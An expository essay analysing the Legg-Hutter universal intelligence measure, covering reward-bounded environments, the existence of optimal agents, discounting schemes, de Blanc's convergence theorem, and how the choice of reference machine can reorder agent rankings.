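An agent that claims the reward in cycle 2 gets 0.5, one that claims it in cycle 10 gets 0.9, and one that claims it in cycle 1,000 gets 0.999. The total is always below 1, so the environment belongs to E. But it has no best agent, because an agent that claims the reward could always get more by claiming it one cycle later, and an agent that waits for ever gets 0. Choosing the cycle at random doesn't help, since an average of numbers below 1 is also below 1.

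This is a problem for any agent that looks for the best action one cycle at a time. Suppose an agent knows that it is in this environment and always takes the action that keeps the highest total within reach. Claiming the reward in cycle t gives 1 − 1/t, while waiting keeps all the larger later rewards available. The agent therefore waits in every cycle and ends up with the lowest possible total.

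Discounting removes the difficulty. With weights of 0.9^t, the best time to claim is cycle 4, which gives a discounted reward of about 0.49. More generally, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists conditions under which every environment has an optimal agent: rewards lie between 0 and 1, there are finitely many actions and perceptions, and the discount weights have a finite sum.

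*Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) contains the main steps of a proof that some deterministic agent attains the maximum value. Two agents count as close if they act alike for a long time. With finitely many actions and perceptions, the set of deterministic agents is then compact, which means that any infinite sequence of them has a subsequence that converges to an agent in the set. Discounting makes value continuous, because agents that act alike for many cycles can differ only in later rewards, which carry little total weight. A continuous function on a compact set always has a maximum.

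Continuity fails in the waiting environment. The agents that claim in cycles 10, 100, 1,000 and so on converge to the agent that never claims. Their total rewards approach 1, but that agent's total reward is 0.

Restricting rewards to a finite set would help only in part. In a deterministic environment, finitely many reward values allow only finitely many totals up to 1, so one of them is the highest. But if rewards are random, there may be no highest expected total. For example, if claiming in cycle t wins 1 with probability 1 − 1/t and 0 otherwise, the only rewards are 0 and 1, yet waiting one more cycle to claim always raises the expected reward.

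All this casts doubt on the claim that AIXI has the highest possible Υ, which is true only if some agent attains a maximum. Legg and Hutter said in 2006 that the claim is easy to prove. Their 2007 paper and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) repeat the claim, but none of the three papers proves that a maximum exists.

The waiting environment alone doesn't refute the claim, because Υ is an agent's value in a mixture of all reward-bounded environments. Waiting loses reward in some of the others, such as those that give no reward after cycle 100, and these losses might make some agent the best overall. But the standard proof doesn't apply, because Υ isn't continuous either. Compare an agent that always chooses 0 with agents that copy it until cycle t and then choose 1. As t grows, the copies' total rewards in the waiting environment approach 1, while the original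 agent's total stays at 0.

No other environment can cancel this gap. Rewards are never negative, so a copy that imitates the original agent for more than n cycles has an expected total reward at least as large as the original's over its first n cycles. In the limit, the copies' scores therefore exceed the original's by at least the weight of the waiting environment.

Legg and Hutter's claim therefore needs its own proof. It is better supported in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which includes a discount factor in the formula for V to make clear that V converges. The existence theorem covers that version if the sets of actions and perceptions are finite, and the Two Coins Game becomes admissible without changes.

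In Legg and Hutter's own version, the scores have a least upper bound of at most 1, and there are agents that score arbitrarily close to it, but it is not certain that any agent reaches it. This does not affect comparisons between two given agents, because each still has a definite score, Υ.

### Whether a universe must respect the limit

Another objection is that the limit is unrealistic. The forum post *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* treats the bound on total future reward as a form of discounting and objects to it as a constraint. Legg and Hutter include the objection among the common criticisms of their work. They say that a bounded total is natural in an artificial game, but if the environment is the universe the agent lives in, it seems unreasonable to expect such a bound to hold.

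They again reply that the limit applies to the goal system that assigns the rewards, not to the universe. This reply succeeds as far as the world's behaviour is concerned, because the limit excludes no computable pattern of events. Any computable world, however long it lasts and whatever happens in it, can be combined with a goal system that stops giving rewards when the total reaches 1. The resulting environment belongs to E, and the agent's observations can stay the same.

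The limit excludes some goals, which matters because the informal definition of intelligence is about achieving goals. Suppose an agent has to keep a lighthouse lit forever, and every night is worth the same. No reward scheme within the limit can express this goal. If each night is worth c, the agent reaches the limit after at most 1/c nights, and after that its reward no longer depends on whether the light is on.

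Making each success worth less than the one before, whenever it happens, is one way to try to avoid this, but agents that succeed at different rates can then tie. If the nth lit night is worth 1/(n(n+1)), the total after n lit nights is n/(n+1), so another lit night always adds something. But an agent that lights the lamp every night and one that lights it every tenth night both approach a total of 1, just as two agents pressing a button at different rates both had infinite totals when there was no limit.

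The goal system can distinguish between these two agents only if its rewards depend on when the successes happen. So even if the limit is moved from the universe to the goal system, someone still has to decide how much a lit night ten years from now is worth compared with one tonight.

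## A fast learner against a slow one: time preference inside the environment

The relative value of early and late rewards matters most when one agent learns quickly and another learns better. In an example from Legg and Hutter's 2007 paper, one agent, called F here, quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. The other, called S, explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 per cycle, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. If F earns 0.9 from the start, it has 90 after 100 cycles and S has 36. Both have 576 after 640 cycles, and after 1,000 cycles S leads by 936 to 900.

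Legg and Hutter don't say which agent is better. As with agents C and D, the answer depends on the time preference. But C and D had equal long-run averages, while here S has the higher average, 1.0 against 0.9, which is a real reason to prefer it.

### The weight of the first 80 cycles

Suppose we multiply the reward of each cycle by a fixed weight, and the weights sum to 1. F then scores 0.9 whatever the weights are. If T is the share of the weight that falls after cycle 80, S scores

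0.2(1 − T) + 1.0·T = 0.2 + 0.8T

This is above 0.9 only if T is above 7/8, so S wins only if the first 80 cycles carry less than an eighth of the weight.

With geometric weights, T = γ^80, so S scores 0.2 + 0.8γ^80. S wins only if γ exceeds about 0.9983, an effective horizon of about 600 cycles. The required horizon grows with the learning period. If S needed 8,000 cycles to learn, the horizon would have to exceed about 60,000 cycles.

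S also loses with weights proportional to 1/k². Less than 1% of the total weight falls after cycle 80, so S scores about 0.21. The horizon grows with the agent's age, but at the start of the interaction it is only about one cycle. With weights proportional to k^(-α), S wins only if α is below about 1.03.

The task as described is not reward-bounded, since F's total passes 1 in the second cycle. The environment can meet the limit by multiplying each reward by its weight from one of these sets. If the agents behave as before, their expected total rewards are then the scores just calculated. *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) explains the limit as a way to compare performances meaningfully over endless time. For F and S, the limit makes both totals finite, but the choice of weights determines which is larger.

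Υ includes a version of the task for every computable weighting of this kind. F scores higher on some versions and S on others. S can never lead by more than 0.1, while F can lead by almost 0.7, so to score higher overall, S needs far more weight on the patient versions than F needs on the impatient ones. Each version's weight in Υ depends on the length of its program, which depends on the reference machine.

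*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) shows how much the choice of machine can matter. For any environment, it constructs a machine that gives that environment a weight of 1/2 and makes the total weight of all the others as small as one likes. The chosen environment gets the one-bit program 1, and every other program gets a string of zeros in front. With eight zeros, the other environments have a total weight of at most 1/256. If the chosen environment is the version with γ = 0.999, S scores at least 0.469 and F at most 0.454. If it is the version with γ = 0.99, F scores at least 0.45 and S at most 0.283.

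### When discounting and averaging agree

The choice of weights would matter less if discounting and averaging ranked agents in the same way. Hutter proved in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that the two give the same value in the limit, for any sequence of rewards, if the weights never increase from one cycle to the next and both limits exist. The first limit is the average reward over the first m cycles as m grows. The second is the discounted reward from cycle k onwards, divided by the total weight of those cycles, as k grows.

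Either limit may fail to exist. If the rewards alternate between 1 and 0, the average tends to 1/2, but with γ = 0.9 the discounted value keeps switching between 0.526 and 0.474. The discounted value varies more if the rewards come in runs of increasing length: one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on. The average still tends to 1/2, but the geometrically discounted value swings between close to 0 and close to 1, because the horizon is fixed and the runs eventually become longer than it. The horizon under quadratic weights grows in proportion to k and covers more and more runs, so the discounted value also tends to 1/2.

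Hutter generalized this into a rule about how fast the horizon grows. If it grows at least in proportion to k, the discounted limit exists whenever the average does. If it grows at most in proportion to k, the average exists whenever the discounted limit does. Quadratic weights meet both conditions, and Hutter recommends them.

From cycle 81 onwards, S is worth 1.0 and F is worth 0.9 under any weights, which matches their long-run averages. But they match only because we start counting after S has finished learning. Legg and Hutter's V counts reward from the first cycle, so we can't use Hutter's theorem to determine which agent has the higher V.

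Another approach keeps the starting point and moves γ towards 1. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) does this for a restricted class of environments. It treats the problem of maximising average reward as a discounted problem with γ close to 1, where the best normalised discounted value is close to the best average. S's score of 0.2 + 0.8γ^80 tends to 1 as γ approaches 1. But the longer learning takes, the closer γ must be to 1, and Υ includes environments in which learning can take any length of time. Hutter also warned that the policy obtained in the limit can perform very poorly.

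### How much of the reward comes early

The table shows the share of the total weight that falls in the first 10 and the first 100 cycles. An agent that earned the highest possible reward in every cycle would collect the same shares of its total reward in those cycles. F scores 0.9 in every row.

| Weight of cycle k, before scaling to a sum of 1 | First 10 cycles | First 100 cycles | Score of S |
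|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(-k) | 99.9% | nearly 100% | 0.20 |
| 1/k² | 94.2% | 99.4% | 0.21 |
| 1/((k+1) ln²(k+1)) | 80.6% | 89.7% | 0.29 |
| 0.95^k | 40.1% | 99.4% | 0.21 |
| 0.99^k | 9.6% | 63.4% | 0.56 |
| 0.999^k | 1.0% | 9.5% | 0.94 |
| Equal for 1,000 cycles, then 0 | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.94 |

Slowly shrinking weights can still favour the start heavily. The weights in the third row are close to the slowest-shrinking type in Hutter's list, with a horizon that grows roughly as k², yet the first 10 cycles carry four-fifths of the total weight. Geometric weights with γ = 0.999 eventually shrink much faster but leave 99% of the weight for cycles after the tenth. A growing horizon therefore keeps an agent far-sighted as it ages without ensuring that much of the weight remains once it has had time to learn.

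Hernández-Orallo's central objection to the limit in *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time* (2010) is that, in the overwhelming majority of reward-bounded environments, the first actions matter astronomically more than the rest. An agent is typically still exploring when it takes them. Flatter weights reduce the problem, but the early actions, whether dozens or millions, still account for most of the total reward.

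The second half of this objection holds for any fixed weights with a finite sum, because 99% of the weight always falls within some finite number of cycles, about 4,600 when γ = 0.999. But that number can be arbitrarily large, so the limit doesn't force an environment to favour the first dozen actions. Hernández-Orallo doesn't prove the claim about an overwhelming majority. The rewards of 2^(-k) in Legg and Hutter's own examples fit his description, but short programs can also spread reward evenly over 1,000 cycles or give none until cycle 1,000,000.

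There is also a case for giving early rewards more weight. In the 2007 paper, Legg and Hutter discuss whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and conclude that intelligence seems to be the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows. An agent that handles a hard problem at once may only be showing experience. Handling it eventually may need little intelligence, since an agent could try a vast number of solutions. On this view F deserves some credit for its speed, but whether 80 cycles is slow depends on how hard the task is.

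Hibbard notes that an agent needs time to learn a new environment, which suggests measuring its value later or in the limit, but that measuring from the first cycle rewards fast learning. He adds that lucky choices in the early cycles of simple environments may count for more than good choices in difficult ones.

The alternation task, which gives a reward of 2^(-k) in cycle k if the last two actions differed, shows how this can happen. Suppose one agent is fixed to alternate for its first 12 actions and then repeat the same action forever. Another acts at random for 12 actions, discovers the rule and alternates from then on. The first receives a total reward of 0.2499, and the second an expected total of 0.1251. The agent that never learns gets almost twice as much as the one that does, because its fixed plan happens to suit the opening cycles. It would lose this advantage in environments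 that reward different opening moves, but in this task the total mostly depends on the opening cycles.

Hibbard also gives a reason to let each environment have its own reward schedule. If every environment has the same time weights, even the best agents' total rewards shrink towards 0 as environments become more complex and take longer to learn. With weights of 1/(k(k+1)), for example, an agent that needs a million cycles to find the right action has only about a millionth of the weight left. A reward-bounded environment can instead delay its entire reward of 1 until the search is over. As an alternative, Hibbard proposes a finite model in which the time weights depend on the number of states an environment can be in, so that agents can have longer to learn in larger environments.

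### Is the limit a discount function in disguise?

Hernández-Orallo makes the more basic objection that the limit doesn't remove the discount function, which Legg and Hutter introduced the limit to avoid choosing. He argues that the function is still there, "hardwired in the environment", because dividing the reward of cycle i by 2^i makes any environment with rewards from 0 to 1 reward-bounded.

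One could reply that nobody has to pick a schedule, because Υ covers all the computable ones and gives simpler ones more weight. Hernández-Orallo answers that this is basically the same as dropping the limit and drawing a discount function from a universal distribution, in which simpler functions are more probable.

He is right in one direction. If a computable environment has rewards from 0 to 1, multiplying them by any computable, rational discount weights that sum to at most 1 gives a reward-bounded environment. A program for the new environment can consist of a program for the original one, a program for the discount weights and a few instructions for combining them. If the first needs 40 bits and the second 15, the result needs at most 55 bits plus a constant. Υ therefore includes every such combination, with at least a fixed fraction of the weight it would get from choosing the environment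 and the discount function separately.

The converse is false, since some environments that satisfy the limit cannot be reproduced by fixed weights with a finite sum. If an environment's reward in cycle k is always w_k times a raw reward of at most 1, then w_k must be at least as large as the highest reward the environment could ever give in cycle k. The weights can therefore have a finite sum only if these highest rewards do. The limit is a weaker condition because it restricts the sum along each history separately, and different histories can have their large rewards in different cycles.

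The waiting environment, which gives a single reward of (k−1)/k if the agent claims it in cycle k, meets the limit but fails this test. The weights would have to be at least 1/2 in cycle 2, 2/3 in cycle 3, 3/4 in cycle 4 and so on, so their sum would be infinite. A puzzle that gives a reward of 1 when the agent solves it, however long that takes, also meets the limit and fails the test. The puzzle contains no discount function, since the agent gets 1 whether it finishes in cycle 10 or cycle 10,000,000. Such environments aren't unusual, because "give a reward of 1 the first time the agent does this" is a short instruction.

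The comparison between a fast learner F and a slow learner S changes if the environment accepts only one solution. Suppose F immediately submits a solution worth 0.9, while S explores for 80 cycles and submits one worth 1.0. S scores higher, and the comparison doesn't require weighting the cycles. Most of the difficulty in comparing F and S comes from tasks that offer a steady stream of rewards.

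Drawing a discount function at random also adds less variety than Hernández-Orallo's wording suggests. Suppose function j has probability p_j and gives cycle k the weight w_jk. If the draw doesn't depend on the environment, an agent's expected score for rewards r_k is

Σ_j p_j Σ_k w_jk r_k = Σ_k (Σ_j p_j w_jk) r_k

The sum in brackets is a single weight for cycle k, and it is the same in every environment. Choosing a discount function at random is therefore equivalent to using a single averaged one. If γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999 are equally likely, S scores 0.75 on average and loses to F. With a universal distribution over all computable discount functions, the averaged weight of cycle k is within a constant factor of 2^(-K(k)), the weight Hutter had preferred in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. The external version uses the same schedule in every environment, whereas under the reward limit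 the schedule can differ between environments and depend on what the agent does.

The agent receives the raw rewards if an evaluator applies the weights afterwards, but shrunken rewards if the environment applies them, which can mislead a simple learner. Suppose button A has a raw reward of 0.5 and button B a raw reward of 1, and the environment multiplies the reward of cycle k by 2^(-k). An agent that first gets a reward from A in cycle 2 and from B in cycle 4 receives 0.125 and then 0.0625. If it compares average past rewards, as Legg and Hutter's basic agent does, it will at first prefer A, although B is twice as good. With external weights it would see 0.5 and 1 and prefer B. A cleverer agent could work out the shrinkage, so applying the weights inside the environment also tests whether an agent can recognise the schedule.

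Hernández-Orallo raises two other problems. A random agent's expected total reward typically rises with the length of the test, so the result depends on when the tester stops. Because rewards are never negative, a child or a chimpanzee would also have an incentive to act quickly and rashly. These problems led him to prefer balanced environments, in which random behaviour earns zero reward on average.

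### Where later papers put the weights

Hibbard puts the weights back into the formula for V, with the requirement that they sum to 1:

V = E(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …)

He remarks that Legg and Hutter had combined the w's into the r's. That is true of the weighted versions of the F and S task but not of the puzzle, so his formula defines a different score. Its practical advantage is that an environment can give rewards forever even if they come from a fixed finite set, as they do in Hibbard's paper.

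Other papers have used both conventions. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, which Hutter co-wrote, has a separate discount function and a normalisation factor in its notation alongside "Legg-Hutter intelligence". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* likewise scales values to lie between 0 and 1. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) mentions the compromise of requiring the nth reward to lie between −2^(-n) and 2^(-n). This limits each reward and gives every environment the schedule in the first row of the table. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) follows Legg and Hutter in leaving any discounting to the environments.

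Recent work on universal AI mostly puts the weights outside the environment. Wyeth and Hutter allow any non-negative weights with a finite sum. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use rewards from 0 to 1 with normalised geometric weights, and discuss other weights in an appendix. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) restates Legg and Hutter's sum without weights or a limit, giving total reward as an example of performance. It then replaces the sum with a finite list of tasks scored from 0 to 1, which avoids the problem.

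Kim and Lee's paper shows why external weights are convenient. Their agent predicts the discounted reward that will follow each action without modelling its environment, and it looks only a fixed number of cycles ahead. With γ = 0.99, rewards more than 459 cycles away can change the normalised total by at most 0.01 in any environment. Legg and Hutter's limit gives no such cut-off, because a puzzle can give its whole reward after any number of cycles.

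The drawback is that the choice of γ again decides some comparisons. On the F and S task with its original rewards, Kim and Lee's formula ranks F higher when γ = 0.99 and S higher when γ = 0.999.

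## Why all environments share one ceiling, and what the scores then compare

Like Legg and Hutter's limit, discount weights that sum to 1 prevent any agent from getting a total reward of more than 1 from any environment. If each environment instead had its own finite limit, Υ could still be infinite, because it is a sum over infinitely many environments.

### Environments that pay 1, 2, 3 and so on

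Suppose environment number n gives a reward of 1 in each of its first n cycles and nothing afterwards, whatever the agent does. No single reward exceeds 1, and every environment's total reward is finite. The total is 5 in environment 5 and 1,000,000 in environment 1,000,000.

A program for environment n needs some fixed instructions and a description of n. In binary, n takes about log n bits (all logarithms here are to base 2). The machine also has to know where the number ends, because its programs are prefix-free. The program can therefore first state how many digits n has, which takes about log log n bits, and write each of those bits twice so that an unequal pair can mark the end. This gives

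K ≤ log n + 2 log log n + c,

where c doesn't depend on n. For n = 1,000,000 the first two terms come to about 29 bits.

The weight of environment n is then at least 2^(-c) / (n (log n)²). Its total reward is n, so it contributes at least 2^(-c) / (log n)² to the score. Each environment from 2 to N contributes at least 2^(-c) / (log N)², so together they contribute at least (N − 1) · 2^(-c) / (log N)². This bound grows without limit as N increases, and even if c is 100, it passes 1 by the time N reaches 2^114. Every agent therefore scores infinity, so the score can't rank them.

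Making the total rewards grow more slowly doesn't help. If environment n gives a total reward of only log n, a short program can still search for the first environment that gives at least m. Describing that environment takes about as many bits as describing m, so there are again environments that give at least 1, 2, 3 and so on, described in about the same number of bits as before. A similar search works for any computable totals with no upper limit.

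### De Blanc's theorem

The problem goes well beyond total reward, as de Blanc (2009) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*. The theorem concerns an agent that assigns a utility to each infinite sequence of perceptions and judges a policy by its expected utility. It has three conditions:

1. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment, meaning here a computable function from actions to perceptions.
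2. A program can work out, from an environment's description, a positive number that its probability is at least as large as.
3. Utility is "computably unbounded" from above. For any level, some finite run of perceptions that continues the history so far guarantees a utility above that level, and a program can confirm it.

Every policy's expected utility is then either infinite or undefined, and it is undefined if utility is also computably unbounded from below. This holds after any history, so the agent can't avoid the problem by learning more about its environment.

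The proof uses a function B, where B(j) is the largest number that any of the first j programs on a list prints before halting. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each program that prints a number, de Blanc builds an environment that agrees with the history so far and then shows the agent perceptions worth at least that number, whatever the agent does. The probabilities of these environments have a computable lower bound, and B exceeds the reciprocal of that bound infinitely often. Infinitely many environments therefore each add at least 1 to the expected utility.

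The same argument applies to total reward. Rewards are part of the agent's perceptions, and the sum of the rewards so far is a guaranteed minimum for the total, and this sum can grow past any number.

De Blanc lists several ways to make expected utility converge and suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest. Another is to consider fewer environments. A third is to use an uncomputable utility function. For example, if utility is the Kolmogorov complexity of the perceptions, it has no upper limit but its expected value is finite. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) had already shown, in a simpler setting, that expected utilities for a computable utility function converge if and only if the function is bounded.

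Legg and Hutter's limit combines the first two solutions. It excludes environments that could give a total reward above 1, so total reward is bounded in those that remain. Wyeth and Hutter go further in their generalisation of AIXI by requiring utility to be continuous, so that a best policy exists. If there are finitely many actions and perceptions, every continuous utility function is bounded, but some bounded ones, such as the one in the waiting environment, are not continuous.

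The number 1 is only a convention. A ceiling of 100 would also give finite scores, provided it applied to every environment.

### A common ceiling without a common scale

The ceiling stops any environment from affecting a comparison by more than its weight, but many environments affect it far less. Dividing the rewards of any task in E by 1,000 gives another task in E that, at equal complexity, counts a thousandth as much. Since each extra bit of program halves the weight, dividing the rewards by 1,000 has the same effect as lengthening the program by about ten bits.

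Copies of a task with scaled-down rewards distort the score little, because the instruction to divide the rewards usually makes their programs longer, which also lowers their weight. Reward scale is a bigger problem between different tasks. Suppose a maze and a number puzzle each need a 50-bit program, but the maze gives a reward of 1 for a solution and the puzzle gives 0.001. If two agents are otherwise equal, the one that solves only the maze scores higher than the one that solves only the puzzle, even if the puzzle is much harder.

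An environment's influence on a comparison between agents depends on how far apart their total rewards can be. Totals range from 0 to 1/4 in the alternation task and from 1/32 to 1/6 on the playground slide. If the two environments' programs were equally long, the alternation task could make almost twice as much difference.

No program can rescale every environment so that the worst possible agent gets 0 and the best gets 1, because an environment's highest possible total, like its compliance with the limit, can depend on whether some program ever halts. Rescaling would also exaggerate trivial differences. If an environment's possible totals ranged only from 0.500 to 0.501, they would be stretched to range from 0 to 1.

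The weights are open to dispute. In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, Hibbard objects that easy environments earn more credit than difficult ones, the reverse of how we judge human intelligence. For any positive number ε, however small, all but finitely many environments together contribute less than ε to the score. Hibbard had earlier suggested that the mismatch arises because Occam's razor favours short programs as answers, whereas the programs here are questions, and longer ones arguably deserve more weight because they are harder. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

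Complex environments can still matter as a group. There are 2^90 whole numbers from 2^90 to 2^91 - 1, and each has a description of at most 105 + c bits. If each number defines a different environment, such as a lock with that number as its combination, then each environment has a weight of at least 2^(-105-c), and together they have a weight of at least 2^(-15-c).

### What a difference between two scores means

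Some environments give every agent the same total reward. They add the same amount to every score, so they don't affect rankings or the differences between scores, but they do change the ratios. Suppose two agents score 0.02 and 0.01. If we halve all the weights and give the other half to an environment where every agent gets a total reward of 1, the scores become 0.51 and 0.505. The first score was twice the second, and now it is only about 1% higher. It is therefore meaningless to call one agent twice as intelligent as another because its score is twice as high. Alexander and Hutter similarly point out that when scores can be negative, adding a simple environment that gives every agent a reward of 1 can make them all positive.

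A difference between two scores has a clearer meaning. If one agent scores 0.01 more than another on a given reference machine, its expected total reward is 0.01 higher in an environment drawn at random according to that machine's weights.

*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* gives another way to interpret the scale. Suppose an agent tosses a coin before the interaction begins to decide which of two other agents to imitate throughout. Its expected reward in every environment is the average of theirs, so its score is the average of their scores. If the two agents score 0.2 and 0.4, it scores 0.3. Agents in Legg and Hutter's framework have no private coin or memory, but the paper proves that a suitable rule for choosing actions from the history gives exactly the same results. On this measure, any agent that scores 0.3 therefore counts the same as an even chance of getting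 either of the other two.

Because of the common ceiling, no agent can lead another by more than 1 in any environment. An overall lead of 0.01 therefore requires the environments where the leader does better to have a total weight of at least 0.01, but there can be very few of them. Suppose an agent leads by 0.6 in one environment with a weight of 1/64 and trails by 0.001 in all the others. The first environment adds about 0.0094 to its overall lead and the others subtract at most 0.001, so it scores higher despite doing worse in every environment but one.

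### One environment with half the weight

All these comparisons depend on the choice of reference machine, which can greatly change the environments' weights. In Hibbard's construction, with ten zeros in front of every other program, the chosen environment has a weight of 1/2 and all the others together have at most 2^(-10), or 1/1,024.

If one agent's expected total reward in the chosen environment is d higher than another's, that adds d/2 to its lead in overall score. Even if the second agent led by the full 1 in every other environment, it could recover at most 1/1,024, so the first agent must score higher whenever d is above 1/512, or about 0.002. This argument depends on the common ceiling. Without it, the second agent could make up any deficit with a large enough reward in just one other environment.

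Legg and Hutter ranked Deep Blue below a very simple learning agent. But if the chosen environment is a single game of chess that Deep Blue nearly always wins and the simple agent nearly always loses, Deep Blue scores almost 1/2 higher.

Scores on such a machine measure little that anyone would call intelligence. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* proves that for any deterministic agent in a deterministic environment, another agent can get the same total reward while ignoring everything it perceives, by repeating the first agent's actions from memory. So if the environment chosen for Hibbard's machine is deterministic, every deterministic agent scores within 1/1,024 of some agent that ignores everything it perceives.

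In the journal version of this work, *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2011) concludes that the measure needs a constraint on reference machines to be unbiased. Hibbard also shows that weighting environments equally does not solve the problem. This second result concerns equally weighted environments that have a fixed number of states and never return to the same state. For each environment that gives a certain reward for some action in some state, there is a twin that gives a different reward there and is otherwise identical. The agent can't tell the twins apart until it collects that reward, and it never returns to that state to use what it has learned. All agents therefore get the same score, the average of the possible rewards. A useful measure has to give more weight to environments in which past experience helps predict what happens next.

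### Can any ranking survive a change of machine?

A machine that puts half its weight on chess is an extreme case, but no agent beats another on every machine. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows this by proving that every agent is "Pareto optimal", meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. The proof takes a history after which two agents act differently and constructs an environment that reproduces that history. The environment then gives a reward of 1 forever for one agent's next action and 0 forever for any other.

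The construction also works with Legg and Hutter's limit if the environment gives out whatever remains of the total reward of 1. Suppose two deterministic agents act differently after some history they could both produce, with some reward still available. One such environment gives more reward to the first agent, and another gives more to the second. If we give either environment half the weight and put enough zeros in front of the other programs, the agent that does better in that environment gets the higher score. Any two such agents can therefore be ranked in either order by choosing a different machine.

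AIXI can also score poorly if its reference machine differs from the one used for the score. Suppose the chosen environment gives a reward of 1 if the agent's first action is to rest and 0 otherwise. On Hibbard's machine with ten zeros, an agent that always rests scores at least 1/2, and no agent scores more than 1/2 + 1/1,024. If AIXI's first action is anything else, it scores at most 1/1,024. The environment is computable even though AIXI isn't, because its program only needs to specify one action. Leike and Hutter give a similar environment nearly all the weight, which brings AIXI's score as close to 0 as they like while the best possible score approaches 1.

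They also show that a bad machine can make AIXI behave badly, with what they call a dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, the prior can put nearly all its weight on an environment that behaves like the usual mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, and gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. While the agent follows the policy, this environment and the usual mixture predict exactly the same observations, so the agent never finds evidence against this environment. With the parameter ε set to 0.01, AIXI expects less than 0.01 from deviating, so it follows the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so. This version of AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured on an ordinary machine.

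In another construction, only the first m cycles count, and the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. Every program begins with m bits, and each bit determines whether the environment swaps the two actions in the corresponding cycle. All swapping patterns have equal weight, so learning one bit reveals nothing about the next. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and every agent has the same score.

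Leike and Hutter use external discount weights instead of a limit on total reward. This matters for the dogmatic prior because, to show that AIXI's obedience gives it a low score, they need two agents that act alike for many cycles to have nearly equal scores. Discounting ensures this, but Υ with Legg and Hutter's limit doesn't, as the waiting environment showed. The examples with a single rewarded first action need no discounting.

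Rankings are fragile even though Kolmogorov complexity changes by at most a constant between machines. If the complexity of every environment changes by at most c bits, each agent's score changes by a factor of at most 2^c. An agent is therefore sure to stay ahead of another if its score was more than 4^c times the other's. For c = 10, that ratio is over a million. But every agent gets full reward from an environment that gives a total reward of 1 whatever the agent does. If that environment has a 15-bit program, every agent scores at least 2^(-15). Since no score exceeds 1, no ratio can exceed about 33,000, so the guarantee never applies when c = 10.

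Changing the reference machine affects prediction less than it affects rankings. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that an average-case guarantee for a learned predictor keeps its form when the machine changes, although the constants may be large because they grow exponentially with the length of the compiler. A predictor can still be useful with a worse constant, but a constant factor can reverse a ranking.

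### Restricting the machine or naming the context

One response is to exclude machines like Hibbard's. Hibbard recommends an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, arguing that numerical variables describe most of the physical world and let an agent recognise when one situation resembles another. This choice would deliberately favour environments like ours. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness accept that no universal machine is canonical. They note that a machine like the language Lisp would favour environments built from lists, while one like Prolog would favour logical rules. A more complex machine could include three-dimensional space and elementary physics but would be much harder to build.

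Legg and Veness expect a fairly natural machine to avoid Hibbard's worst case, though they expect the choice of machine to matter for limited agents. They argue that very powerful agents such as AIXI will score highly on any machine if they can first train on sample environments. This is plausible, since the samples would show the agent which environments the machine gives more weight. But training first changes what the score measures, because Υ as defined counts reward from the first cycle and allows no training.

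A more formal restriction is to require a short compiler between the chosen machine and some standard one. Leike and Hutter note that this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. Their figures suggest the requirement would also need to be strict. With ε = 0.001, the dogmatic machine can run programs for the original machine with only about ten extra bits. In the other direction, the compiler mainly has to describe the policy, and a policy of doing nothing has a short description. They also describe how Müller tried to find natural machines by letting universal machines simulate one another at random, with shorter compilers more likely, and looking for a stable distribution, but no such distribution exists.

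Later proposals are more modest. One is to require machines to treat rewards and punishments symmetrically. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) suggests that a class of machines that allows arbitrary weights can't have properties desirable for induction. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes agreeing on one machine as a "Schelling point", a choice people settle on because they expect others to do the same. Agreement would let researchers compare their results, but it wouldn't show that the agreed machine weights environments well.

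Some theorems do not depend on the choice of reference machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concedes that its reference machine is arbitrary, then proves its main result about agents and environments for every such machine. A ranking of two agents cannot hold for every reference machine if each agent does better than the other in some environment.

Alexander and Hutter instead treat dependence on the machine as a feature. They suggest that there are many kinds of intelligence, and that one could measure chess intelligence by choosing a machine on which chess-related environments are easiest to program. On this view, the machine that puts half its weight on chess is a reasonable chess test, and Deep Blue's lead on it is legitimate. A comparison is then meaningful if the tester states which machine was used, but the machine has to be fixed before anyone sees the agents,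 since otherwise the tester could pick a machine that favors a particular agent.

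## Balanced environments: Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's alternative

Even when testers agree on a reference machine, they cannot administer Υ as a test, because it covers infinitely many environments, every interaction lasts forever, and no program can compute the weights. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe tried to turn the definition into an "anytime" test for people, apes and programs of any speed. A tester could stop it after a minute for a rough score or leave it running for a better one. The limit on total reward was a serious obstacle to such a test.

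### Finite tests under the limit

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe first make the test finite. The tester draws m environments at random, with simpler ones more likely, lets the agent interact with each for n cycles, and averages the m total rewards. They estimate that the 16 or so simplest environments have about 95% of the weight, so the tester has to discard repeats to keep the same few from coming up again and again. They also replace Kolmogorov complexity, K, with a computable measure that adds the logarithm of an environment's longest response time to the length of its program, so environments that respond slowly count as more complex.

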